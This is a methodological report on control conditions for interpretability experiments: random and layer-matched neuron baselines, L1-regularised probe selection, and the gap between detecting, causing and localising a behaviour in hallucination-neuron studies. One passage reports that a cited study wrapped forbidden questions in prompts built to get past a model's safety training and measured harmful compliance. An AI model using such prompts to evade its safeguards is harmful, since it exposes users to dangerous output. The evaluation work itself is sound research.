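# Controls for selecting neurons and features in interpretability experiments

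## Units, selection and the three claims made about them

Mechanistic interpretability examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how the network produces its outputs. A language model has hundreds of thousands of such parts, often millions. In many studies, researchers select a few parts, change them, observe that the output changes, and conclude that those parts carry a meaning (such as French text) or drive a behaviour (such as making up facts). Whether the conclusion follows depends on what would have happened if they had changed other parts instead. To find out, they need a comparison condition, or *control*, in which they apply the same procedure to parts selected in some other way.

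In this report, "control" always means a comparison. Researchers in this literature also use the word to mean pushing a model's behaviour in some direction. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. It discusses neurons that "causally control" a behaviour and reports a "control neuron intervention" on random neurons.

### Neurons, features and probes

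Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. Given the text "The capital of France is", attention layers copy information about France into the last token's vector, feed-forward blocks (MLPs) add what they compute from it, and the model predicts the next word from the final sum.

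A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP block. Its activation is a single number for each token. The neuron multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a billion-parameter model that fires on the word "return" only when the text is code in the programming language Go. Other neurons are harder to label. *Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

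Because some neurons seem to respond to several subjects, many researchers looked for units that respond to only one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model, trained to rebuild the first model's activations from a few active features out of many. Each feature is a direction in activation space, in practice a particular mixture of neurons. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Gurnee and colleagues, like many others, call any recognisable property of the input a "feature", but here the word refers only to the directions an SAE learns.

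Researchers disagree about how much such features improve on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. Studies that select a few neurons need much the same controls as studies that select a few features, so *unit* here means either.

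A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues ran true and false statements through a model, recorded the activations in its intermediate layers, and trained a linear probe on them to predict which statements were true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results; here, a high total means "true". The middle layers gave the best predictions in small models such as Llama-3-8B.

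Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average, whereas a probe only reads activations. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron that fires on French text, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, with little change on other text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through a larger model, and its error rose by only 2.9%. Results like this make it reasonable to hope that a few units account for most of a model's performance on any one text, but they don't show which units those are.

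Steering pushes activations along a unit's direction to change the output. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge.

### The usual experiment

Most studies that select units follow the same four steps. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed all four to look for neurons associated with hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers.

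1. Collect labelled activations. Gao and colleagues put trivia questions from the dataset TriviaQA to a model ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, and recorded the activations at the tokens that state the answer, separately from those at the other tokens.
2. Score every unit. For each neuron they divided the length of the vector it adds by the length of the whole block's output, which gives a rough measure of the neuron's share in the result. A probe then learned to predict hallucination from these shares, and its weights served as the scores.
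3. Keep the top k. The number k is the *budget*, the most units that the selection may keep. Gao and colleagues kept the neurons with positive weights, which came to between 1 and 35 in every 100,000, depending on the model.
4. Intervene on them. They multiplied the activations of the chosen neurons by a factor between 0 and 3, where 0 is ablation and 1 leaves the model as it was. Then they measured how readily the model accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave way to a doubtful user and obeyed harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, with some dips along the way.

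The probe in step 2 used L1 regularisation. An ordinary probe gives some weight to nearly every unit. L1 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of each weight, so a unit keeps a weight only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weights fall to exactly zero, and the units with nonzero weights are selected. A stronger penalty leaves fewer units.

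Selection methods vary widely. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses L1 selection on the 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to find those that distinguish machine-written text from human text. A second probe, trained on all the neurons and then frozen, measures the effects of interventions, so selection and evaluation use different probes. Other methods score units without using prediction. For example, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ranks neurons by an estimate of how far changing each one would shift the model's answer. In this report, *targeted selection* means any method meant to find meaningful units, as opposed to random or generic ones.

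### Detection, causation and localisation

Three different claims can come out of this experiment, and authors often pass from one to the next without remark.

The detection claim is that the selected units predict a concept or behaviour. Steps 1 to 3 can support it if the experimenter checks the prediction on fresh data. The causal claim is that changing the selected units changes the behaviour. This needs step 4, even if a probe performs well. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) points out that being able to decode a property from a network's activations does not imply that the network uses it. The localisation claim is that the behaviour resides in these units rather than in many others that would serve as well. It is partly a claim about the units that the study did *not* select, and none of the four steps examines those.

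The first two claims can hold while the third fails. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, and two of them, A and B, both have activation 1 on French text and 0 on English text. When active, each adds the same vector to the residual stream, which contributes 2 points towards a reply in French, and the model replies in French whenever the total exceeds 3. An L1-regularised probe for French needs only one of the two, because the other would add nothing to the prediction. Suppose it keeps A, though the choice is an accident of the software or the sample.

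The detection claim is true because A separates French from English without error. The causal claim is also true, because setting A to zero lowers the total on French text from 4 to 2 and the model switches to English. But B would pass both tests equally well, and a study that happened to find B instead would have located the behaviour there on equally good evidence. Comparing A with a random neuron does not expose the mistake of locating the behaviour in A alone, because a single draw from the other 9,999 neurons will almost never pick B.

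Cavus and colleagues repeated the H-Neurons procedure, with some changes, on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 348,160 MLP neurons. On TriviaQA, nine neurons predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.811. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Zeroing the nine lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons selected were strongly correlated with other neurons that the probe could have used. Cavus and colleagues accept the detection and causal claims but reject the strong form of the localisation claim. Because the causal effect is small, the causal claim depends heavily on what the effect is compared with.

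### Compared with what?

The easiest comparison is between a probe and guessing, or between an edited model and the unedited one. This is a poor comparison because so many units can pass it. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about one in 26, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The pushes were strong, up to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, but anyone who tried 26 random neurons in both directions at these strengths could expect about two such replies, and could report either neuron as central to the model's identity.

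Random neurons account for part of both hallucination results. In Gao and colleagues' test on Gemma-3-4B, a classifier built on the selected neurons classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier built on the same number of random neurons reached 62.0%, so 12 of the 26.9 points above guessing required no selection. In the intervention by Cavus and colleagues, ablating random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2%, which accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. They report a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the ablated model with the unmodified one, not with that baseline.

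The contrast between selected and random neurons is sometimes much sharper. Yavuz recounts a demonstration from Cammarata's essay in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after the removal, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead.

The same kind of edit can pass a random control in one setting and fail it in another. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compares edits meant to stop repetition loops with five random edits of the same size. In a model labelled E2B, with its reasoning mode on, the chosen edit left 1 of 48 outputs in a loop, but four of the five random edits did at least as well. With reasoning off, the chosen edit left no outputs in a loop, while the random edits left 8.3% on average. To guard against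 such failures, *Prune to Probe* (2026) does not count a case as evidence for a specific mechanism if random interventions substantially move the output, even where the chosen intervention moves it much further.

Another common control compares the few selected units with all the units. This is often less demanding than it looks. A probe trained on 348,160 activations and only a few thousand examples can easily fit noise, so restricting it to a handful of units may improve its predictions on new data, whichever units are kept. Interventions have a similar problem, because changing every unit disturbs everything else the network does, so changing only a few tends to look cleaner.

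Showing that a few units match the full set also doesn't prove much. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that very small subsets of neurons, even random ones, carry a signal of whether a sentence is grammatical. Neurons chosen by an L1-regularised probe did better than random ones, and their lead grew as fewer neurons were kept. Only a comparison between subsets of equal size could have shown that lead. Comparing ten selected units with all of them changes both which units the probe uses and how many, so the result cannot be credited to the choice of units.

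## Random units in equal number as a control

To run a random-k control, an experimenter draws k units at random from the pool that the selection method searched, then treats them like the selected units, using the same data, kind of probe or edit, and test. A probe on the random units still learns its weights from the labels, so only the choice of units is random. The gap between the selected units' score and the random units' score is the *selection effect*, the part of the result that depends on which k units are used. A single draw may score unusually high or low by chance, so it is better to make many draws and report the spread of their scores.

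Neurons drawn uniformly from a whole network still differ from the selected set in depth. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) found in *NeuroActiSep* that neurons in the lower layers of three language models carry little information about whether the coming answer will be false. Nine selected neurons from the middle layers could therefore outperform nine drawn from the whole network just because of their depth. A layer-matched control removes this advantage by drawing as many random neurons from each layer as the selected set has there, for example six from layer 16 and three from layer 20.

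### Random neurons in the H-Neurons study

Gao and colleagues used a random-k control for detection in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They made the test harder than the training by having the model answer each test question only once, so the test was not limited to questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Some test questions came from TriviaQA, and others were of kinds the classifier had not trained on: web searches, biomedical questions, and questions about entities that Gao and colleagues had invented.

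Classifiers using the selected neurons were more accurate than those using an equal number of random neurons in every comparison but one. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1% with the selected neurons and 50.6% with the random ones. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the classifier trained on trivia did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because an invented entity has no correct answer to recall, whereas the training data contrasted facts the model recalled correctly with facts it got wrong.

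The size of a probe's lead depends on the baseline. Cavus and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment and reported a gap of 0.311, which they described as larger than the original 0.149. The two figures are not directly comparable, because theirs is AUROC above guessing and the original is accuracy above random neurons. In accuracy above guessing, their probe gained 21.2 points, compared with 26.9 for the original on the same model.

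The scaling experiments compared the model only with itself at other scaling factors and had no random-neuron control. In one test, Gao and colleagues answered the model's correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. In another, they wrapped 390 forbidden questions in prompts designed to get past the model's safety training and counted the harmful replies.

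This leaves open how much of the change came from these neurons in particular. Gao and colleagues suggest that large factors may push activations outside their usual range, which would explain why compliance sometimes dipped. Tripling the activations of other neurons could do that too, and a disturbed model might well refuse less often. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, later scaled hallucination neurons and random neurons in three models, and scaling either set changed the rate of false answers by less than one percentage point. They measured factual errors rather than compliance, so their result doesn't show what the original experiments would have found with a control.

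### When random neurons win

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tried to predict hallucinations before the model writes anything, using activations at the last token of the prompt. To score each neuron, they subtract its raw gate value, an intermediate number in the calculation of its activation, from the activation. They average this difference separately over questions the model went on to answer truthfully and questions it answered falsely. They then multiply the distance between the two averages by the length of the vector the neuron writes to the residual stream.

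The experiment used 8,000 questions per model, half answered truthfully and half falsely, from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. Neurons were selected on two thirds of the data and tested on the remaining third, with each third serving once as the test set. The selection was large, with as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (roughly 4,000). The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe on the selected neurons and on several alternatives.

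| Input to the probe | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons (mean of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Final-layer residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| High-variance, low-score neurons | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Random neurons did better than the selected neurons. The random draws differed little, with standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.005, so the selected set falls two to five standard deviations below the average draw. Without the second row, the results would look like strong evidence for the method, because the selected neurons beat the residual stream in all three models and the lowest-scoring neurons are barely better than guessing. The random neurons show that the scoring does not explain the selected neurons' lead over the residual stream.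 Depth may explain it, since both the selected and the random neurons came from every layer and the residual stream only from the last.

The lowest-scoring neurons are a poor control because they make the method look better than it is. A neuron can score low because it hardly varies or writes only a very short vector. Such a neuron gives a probe almost no information about hallucination or anything else. Derogar Odolou and colleagues made this problem worse by penalising large weights without rescaling the probe's inputs, so a neuron with tiny values could contribute only through a large weight, which the penalty discouraged.

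The experimenters anticipated part of this problem and built a second control from neurons in the upper half for variance and the lower half for score. These reached between 0.57 and 0.60, still far below the selected neurons. This control also makes the method look better than it is, though by less. A neuron has a low score when its average hardly differs between true and false answers, so the experimenters used the labels to pick neurons that are bad at the task. In Mistral, the selected neurons beat this group by 0.225 but fall 0.004 short of ordinary random neurons.

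The method does better when it selects fewer neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested neurons chosen on CounterFact on two other question sets, comparing the top 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 with 250 layer-matched random sets of each size. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, with the largest margin at the smallest size. Sixteen selected neurons were enough to beat a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream.

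Results were mixed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The selected neurons beat the average random set in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, by a small margin, up to 128 in Llama, but never in Qwen. Beating the average random set is easier than beating the best of 250. A stricter report would give the share of random sets that matched or beat the selected one.

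Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found much the same pattern on medical questions. They worked with three medical models and one general one, and ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated false answers from correct ones. All the neurons came from a single layer, so the random and selected sets were matched in depth. The selected sets clearly outperformed the random ones only below about 50 neurons, and by about 300 the two performed about equally. The best selected set beat a random set of the same size by only 0.002 to 0.007 in AUROC.

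### Why random sets do so well

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a neuron's average activation differs between true and false answers by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation is measured among answers of the same kind. Suppose we then add the activations of k such neurons, reversing signs where needed so that a higher total indicates a false answer.

The gap between the two averages grows k-fold. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the total grows only by √k, because their variations partly cancel. If the variations of each pair have a correlation r, less of the noise cancels, and the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)r times that of a single neuron. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation D that the whole set achieves:

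D = d × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

*Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* (Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues, 2019) uses an equivalent formula for cells in the visual cortex of macaques. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

If d = 0.2, a single neuron gives an AUROC of only 0.56. A hundred such neurons together give 0.92 if they are uncorrelated, and 0.84 with a correlation of only 0.01. So a hundred neurons that are each close to useless can make a good detector, and if most neurons in a layer are like this, almost any hundred of them would work.

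Correlation also limits D, which approaches d/√r as k grows but never exceeds it. For d = 0.2, the limit is an AUROC of 0.92 when r is 0.01 and 0.67 when r is 0.1. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* presents this kind of limit as one explanation for why single cells often detect a weak stimulus about as well as the whole animal does, even though an animal that pooled many independent cells should do much better.

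The ceiling can also explain why selected neurons lose their lead. A method that ranks neurons one at a time has no reason to avoid duplicates. After the best neuron it may well take several that resemble it, so selection can raise d and r together. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect something like this in their own results, where many of the high-ranking neurons in later layers seem to carry overlapping information. Suppose, to pick some numbers, that selected neurons have d = 0.5 and r = 0.1, while random ones have d = 0.2 and r = 0.01. The formula then gives these AUROCs:

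| k | Selected (d = 0.5, r = 0.1) | Random (d = 0.2, r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The lines cross at about 140 neurons. The exact point isn't meaningful because the values are invented, but the pattern resembles what both hallucination studies found. The selected neurons have a clear lead at small budgets, and it shrinks as the budget grows. At the largest budget, the random neurons do better, as they did on CounterFact.

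The formula is only a guide. It weights every neuron equally, whereas a trained probe learns the weights and can discount duplicates if it has enough data. It also assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, which real ones may not. Vankadaru and colleagues report that the best single neuron in one of their models, Meditron-7B, separates the classes by 1.28 standard deviations. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.82 for that neuron, higher than the 0.80 that their best probe on that model achieved with many neurons.

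They also found that in their four models the first principal component, the direction along which activity varies most, accounted for between 48% and 77% of the variance, and that this direction alone gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79. If most neurons contribute to the direction that carries a signal, any few hundred neurons are enough to estimate the signal.

Random subsets work in image models too. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) drew random neurons from the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. A linear probe on 20% of the layer's neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. Different draws gave nearly the same result. Once k was large enough, k random neurons also did about as well as the layer's first k principal components, so a random subset captures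 nearly as much of the useful variation as k dimensions can hold.

How well random neurons do depends on the task and the width of the layer. Nanda and colleagues could keep 90% of the full layer's performance on CIFAR-10 with a random 10% of the neurons in a ResNet50 layer, but they needed 80% for a dataset of flower pictures with 102 classes. When they narrowed the layer and retrained the network, its neurons became much less redundant. Random neurons are therefore hard to beat when the layer is wide and the task is a coarse distinction, such as true or false, and easier to beat when the task needs many fine distinctions.

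### How much a lead over random units proves

In a detection experiment, the selected units should outperform random ones because they were chosen using the labels. Gao and colleagues gave their method a further advantage by tuning the strength of the L1 penalty, partly for accuracy on held-out data. Outperforming random neurons shows that the ranking contains some information that carries over to the test, but most sensible rankings based on labels should achieve this, including a simple one like that of Vankadaru and colleagues.

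At a budget of 4,000 neurons, the ranking by Derogar Odolou and colleagues did no better than a random draw. They rightly describe the selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact detector rather than the only neurons with information about hallucination. The neurons still support a detection claim, because their AUROC of 0.825 is well above chance. The result undermines only the idea that the choice of neurons mattered at that budget.

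For a localisation claim, the random units' own score matters as much as the selected units' lead over them. If random neurons reach 0.83, the information is widespread, even if the selected ones reach 0.85. A low random score doesn't show that only the selected neurons carry the information. If 1,000 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B carried the same signal equally well, a random set of nine would include any of them only about once in 39 draws. Nine neurons selected from the 1,000 would therefore beat nearly every random set, but the model would contain 111 separate sets of nine that were just as good.

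An experimenter has to look further down the ranking to find such substitutes. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) does this for Llama2-7B on six language tasks. It ranks all 352,256 MLP neurons by importance, cuts the list into 5,504 consecutive groups of 64, and builds a probe on each group. Accuracy falls only gradually from the top of the list to the bottom, and even the least important groups beat the random baseline.

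## Selection by an L1-regularised probe as the baseline to beat

Any method that uses labels to rank units should beat a random draw. A harder test is to compare it with another selection made from the same labels, usually by an L1-regularised probe. Some studies, including the H-Neurons work, use such a probe as their main method. For more elaborate methods it is a baseline, because the extra effort is worthwhile only if they find something the probe misses.

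### How the L1 penalty removes units

Suppose an experimenter has n labelled examples. For example i, xᵢ is the list of activations and yᵢ is the label, +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The probe has a weight wⱼ for each unit j and a constant b. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first term is the logistic loss, which is small when w·xᵢ + b has the same sign as the label and is far from zero. The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. An L2 penalty would be (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² instead.

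No formula gives the best weights for the logistic loss directly, but squared error is easier to solve and shows the same effect. Assume that the activations are standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and uncorrelated with each other. The problem then splits into a separate one for each unit, which is to minimise

½(wⱼ − aⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|

where aⱼ is the weight that the unit would have without a penalty. For positive weights, the slope of this expression is wⱼ − aⱼ + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = aⱼ − λ. That solution is positive only if aⱼ is greater than λ. In the same way, there is a negative solution, aⱼ + λ, only if aⱼ is less than −λ. If aⱼ lies between −λ and λ, the expression increases in both directions from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. A single formula, known as soft thresholding, covers all three cases:

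wⱼ = sign(aⱼ) × max(|aⱼ| − λ, 0)

With an L2 penalty, the best weight is aⱼ/(1 + λ), which is zero only if aⱼ is zero. L1 differs because it pulls a weight towards zero with constant strength λ, however small the weight gets, whereas the L2 pull is λ times the weight and so weakens as the weight shrinks.

The table shows the effect on three neurons.

| Neuron | No penalty | L1, λ = 0.2 | L1, λ = 0.3 | L2, λ = 1 |
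|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The L2 penalty halves every weight and keeps all three neurons. The L1 penalty keeps two neurons when λ is 0.2 and one when it is 0.3.

A similar rule holds for the logistic loss. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (Raff and Holt, 2026) explains that a weight is zero at the optimum if the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is smaller in size than the penalty λ. When λ is large enough that all the weights are zero, and there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the slope for each unit is a quarter of the difference between its average activations in the two classes. As λ falls, the unit with the largest difference is therefore the first to get a nonzero weight. So at k = 1, L1 selection on standardised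 activations picks the same unit as ranking by the difference of class means.

After that, the two methods differ, because the slope for each remaining unit depends on the errors that the probe still makes. A near-duplicate of a unit already in the probe can do little to reduce those errors, so L1 selection tends to skip it, while a ranking by class means would take it next. This makes L1 a stronger baseline when k is more than one or two, although its choice between two near-duplicates may be arbitrary.

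Whether an L1 probe's weights reach exactly zero also depends on how the software applies the penalty. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained L1 probes on SAE features to recognise machine-written text. They applied soft thresholding after every training step, because only adding the penalty to the loss leaves many weights tiny but not zero. Anyone who counted the non-zero weights of a probe trained without thresholding could conclude that it had selected almost every unit.

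### Why it makes a good baseline

An L1 probe uses the same labels as the targeted method, so a difference between their results cannot come from extra information about the concept. The probe also takes little enough compute to run on every concept and layer in a study. It assumes only that a weighted sum of activations can predict the label. If a method is based on a theory of how the network stores facts, comparing it with the probe gives some idea of how much the theory contributes.

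L1 models also have a good record on problems with many inputs and little data. Raff and Holt, who use them to detect malware, think they are still the state of the art for tasks with over a million inputs. Training a probe on several hundred thousand neurons with a few thousand examples is a problem of the same kind.

### A fair comparison, step by step

An experimenter can easily make an L1 probe look bad by tuning it carelessly. The following procedure avoids the most common problems.

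1. Give both methods the same candidate units and the same data. If the targeted method searches only the middle layers, the L1 probe should too. Use separate data for selecting units, tuning the penalty and testing, and keep related examples together. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for SAE features that match visual concepts, splits its data by image, so that patches from one image never appear in both the training and the test set.
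2. Standardise the activations, using means and standard deviations from the training data. Otherwise the penalty favours units whose activations vary widely. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise identical, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, and so incurs a tenth of the penalty. In the data of Dugan and colleagues, the features' peak activations differed by several orders of magnitude. They divided each feature by its typical size but did not subtract the mean, so that inactive features stayed at zero.
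3. Adjust λ until the probe keeps k units, the same number as the targeted method. Choosing λ for accuracy alone often gives a much larger set. Raff and Holt criticise research on L1 software for testing penalties so strong that only about 100 inputs out of millions survive, when the best accuracy usually comes from weaker ones.
4. Discard the weights and fit a new probe to the chosen units without a penalty. L1 shrinks the weights it keeps, and it shrinks small ones proportionally more. In the example above, the weight of neuron 1 is 2.4 times that of neuron 2 without a penalty, but eight times as large when λ is 0.2. If k is large, a light L2 penalty may be necessary to prevent overfitting, but it should be the same for both sets.
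5. Score both sets with the same kind of probe, and not with the one that selected the units. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks the coordinates of attention heads' outputs in two ways: by how much ablating each one lowers the probability of the correct answer, and by how much its activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It then scores the top coordinate from each ranking with the same logistic regression.
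6. Intervene on the L1 units as well, with the same edit, at the same strengths and on the same prompts.
7. Repeat everything on several splits of the data. If the gap between the methods is smaller than its variation from split to split, treat the result as a tie.

Two other baselines are worth adding because they need no training and so take even less compute. One ranks units by the difference between their class means, divided by their standard deviation. The other ranks them by single-unit AUROC, which measures how well each unit separates the classes by itself. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so outliers have little effect and the activations don't need standardising. Both rankings can fill the selection with near-duplicates.

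A dense probe, trained on all the candidate units, is a useful reference because it gives a rough idea of how much a linear probe can learn from the activations. *ESSI* uses one to set the budget, taking the smallest k, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the dense probe's accuracy. If the dense probe has an accuracy of 80% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the target is 76%, so the selection may lose 4 of the 30 points above guessing, which is about 13% rather than 5%. A sparse probe can also score higher than the dense probe, because the dense probe can overfit.

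### Methods compared on language-model neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons of selection methods. They tested more than 100 concepts, such as programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. After each selection, they fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons. The table gives F1 scores on new data, averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each model and concept. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged.

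| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

(Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Optimal search looks for the best possible set of k neurons.)

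L1 selection does worst of the four targeted methods with one neuron and best with eight. One would expect a method that avoids near-duplicates to improve as k, the number of selected neurons, grows. Its poor result with one neuron probably comes from how Gurnee and colleagues used it. They trained one probe on many neurons and took the k with the largest weights, rather than raising the penalty until only k were left. A neuron that predicts well by itself can get a modest weight in such a probe if the probe spreads weight across similar neurons. Had they tuned the penalty to leave one neuron, L1 would mostly have picked the same neuron as the difference of means.

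In theory, no other method should beat optimal search, but Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only the 50 neurons with the largest differences of means and stopped it after a minute. The other methods started from the top 1,024 neurons in a layer. This filter apparently applied to the random neurons too, which would make them a tougher baseline than usual. In the largest model, each layer has 16,384 neurons, so the random draws would have come from the top sixteenth.

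Gurnee and colleagues concluded that no method was best throughout, and recommended the difference of means when speed matters. These results will be hard for any new method to beat, because a calculation that takes a third of a second comes within 0.016 of the best score at every k in the table.

For some concepts, no small set of neurons worked well. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false statements in CounterFact, probes on a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer, and the filter may be why the improvement stopped there. For a concept like this, a comparison at k = 8 can show which method performs least badly, even though none of them has found a compact set.

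### Unequal budgets in a study of medical hallucination

Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected, random and L1 neurons in their July 2026 study of medical hallucination. For each of the four models, they collected about 21,000 answers to questions from four medical datasets. They then picked the layer where a probe trained on activations from around the start of the answer best separated correct from hallucinated answers. They ranked that layer's neurons by single-unit AUROC and also trained an L1 probe on all of them. The scores below are AUROCs.

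| | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best selected neurons | 0.8084 | 0.7960 | 0.7671 | 0.8626 |
| Random neurons (k = 500) | 0.8069 | 0.7890 | 0.7633 | 0.8584 |
| L1 probe | 0.8039 | 0.7997 | 0.7660 | 0.8543 |
| Neurons kept by L1 | 3,806 | 1,619 | 1,767 | 3,046 |
| Neurons in the layer | 14,336 | 11,008 | 11,008 | 14,336 |

In BioMistral, the three scores lie within 0.005 of each other, and the 95% interval for the best one, 0.803 to 0.814, includes the other two. However, the sets differ in size. Vankadaru and colleagues describe the selected and random sets as equal in size, which makes both 500 neurons, whereas the L1 probe kept 3,806, or 27% of the layer.

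The table therefore shows only that L1, with three to eight times as many neurons, scored higher than the random sets in two models and lower in the other two. It does not test L1 selection at k = 500. With fewer neurons, the L1 probe might have done better, since scores in this study peaked at between 300 and 750 neurons and then declined, or worse, if a stronger penalty had removed useful neurons.

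The number of neurons that L1 keeps depends mostly on the penalty strength λ. Vankadaru and colleagues treat this number as an estimate of how many neurons the task needs, but their own random sets are evidence against that reading. If 500 random neurons do as well as the 3,806 that L1 chose, the task does not need 3,806.

At 500 neurons, even a properly matched comparison would have shown little difference between selection methods. Comparing methods is more informative below about 50 neurons, where the choice of neurons still mattered.

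Vankadaru and colleagues ran their interventions on a held-out fifth of the data. They changed the neurons with the highest CETT, a measure of a neuron's share in its layer's output that Gao and colleagues also used. They also pushed activations along the direction in which activity varies most, and along the difference between the average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. For comparison, they changed random neurons, pushed along unrelated directions, and ran the procedure at zero strength.

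Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger changes did not make correct answers reliably more or less likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for changing the selected neurons after correction for multiple tests.

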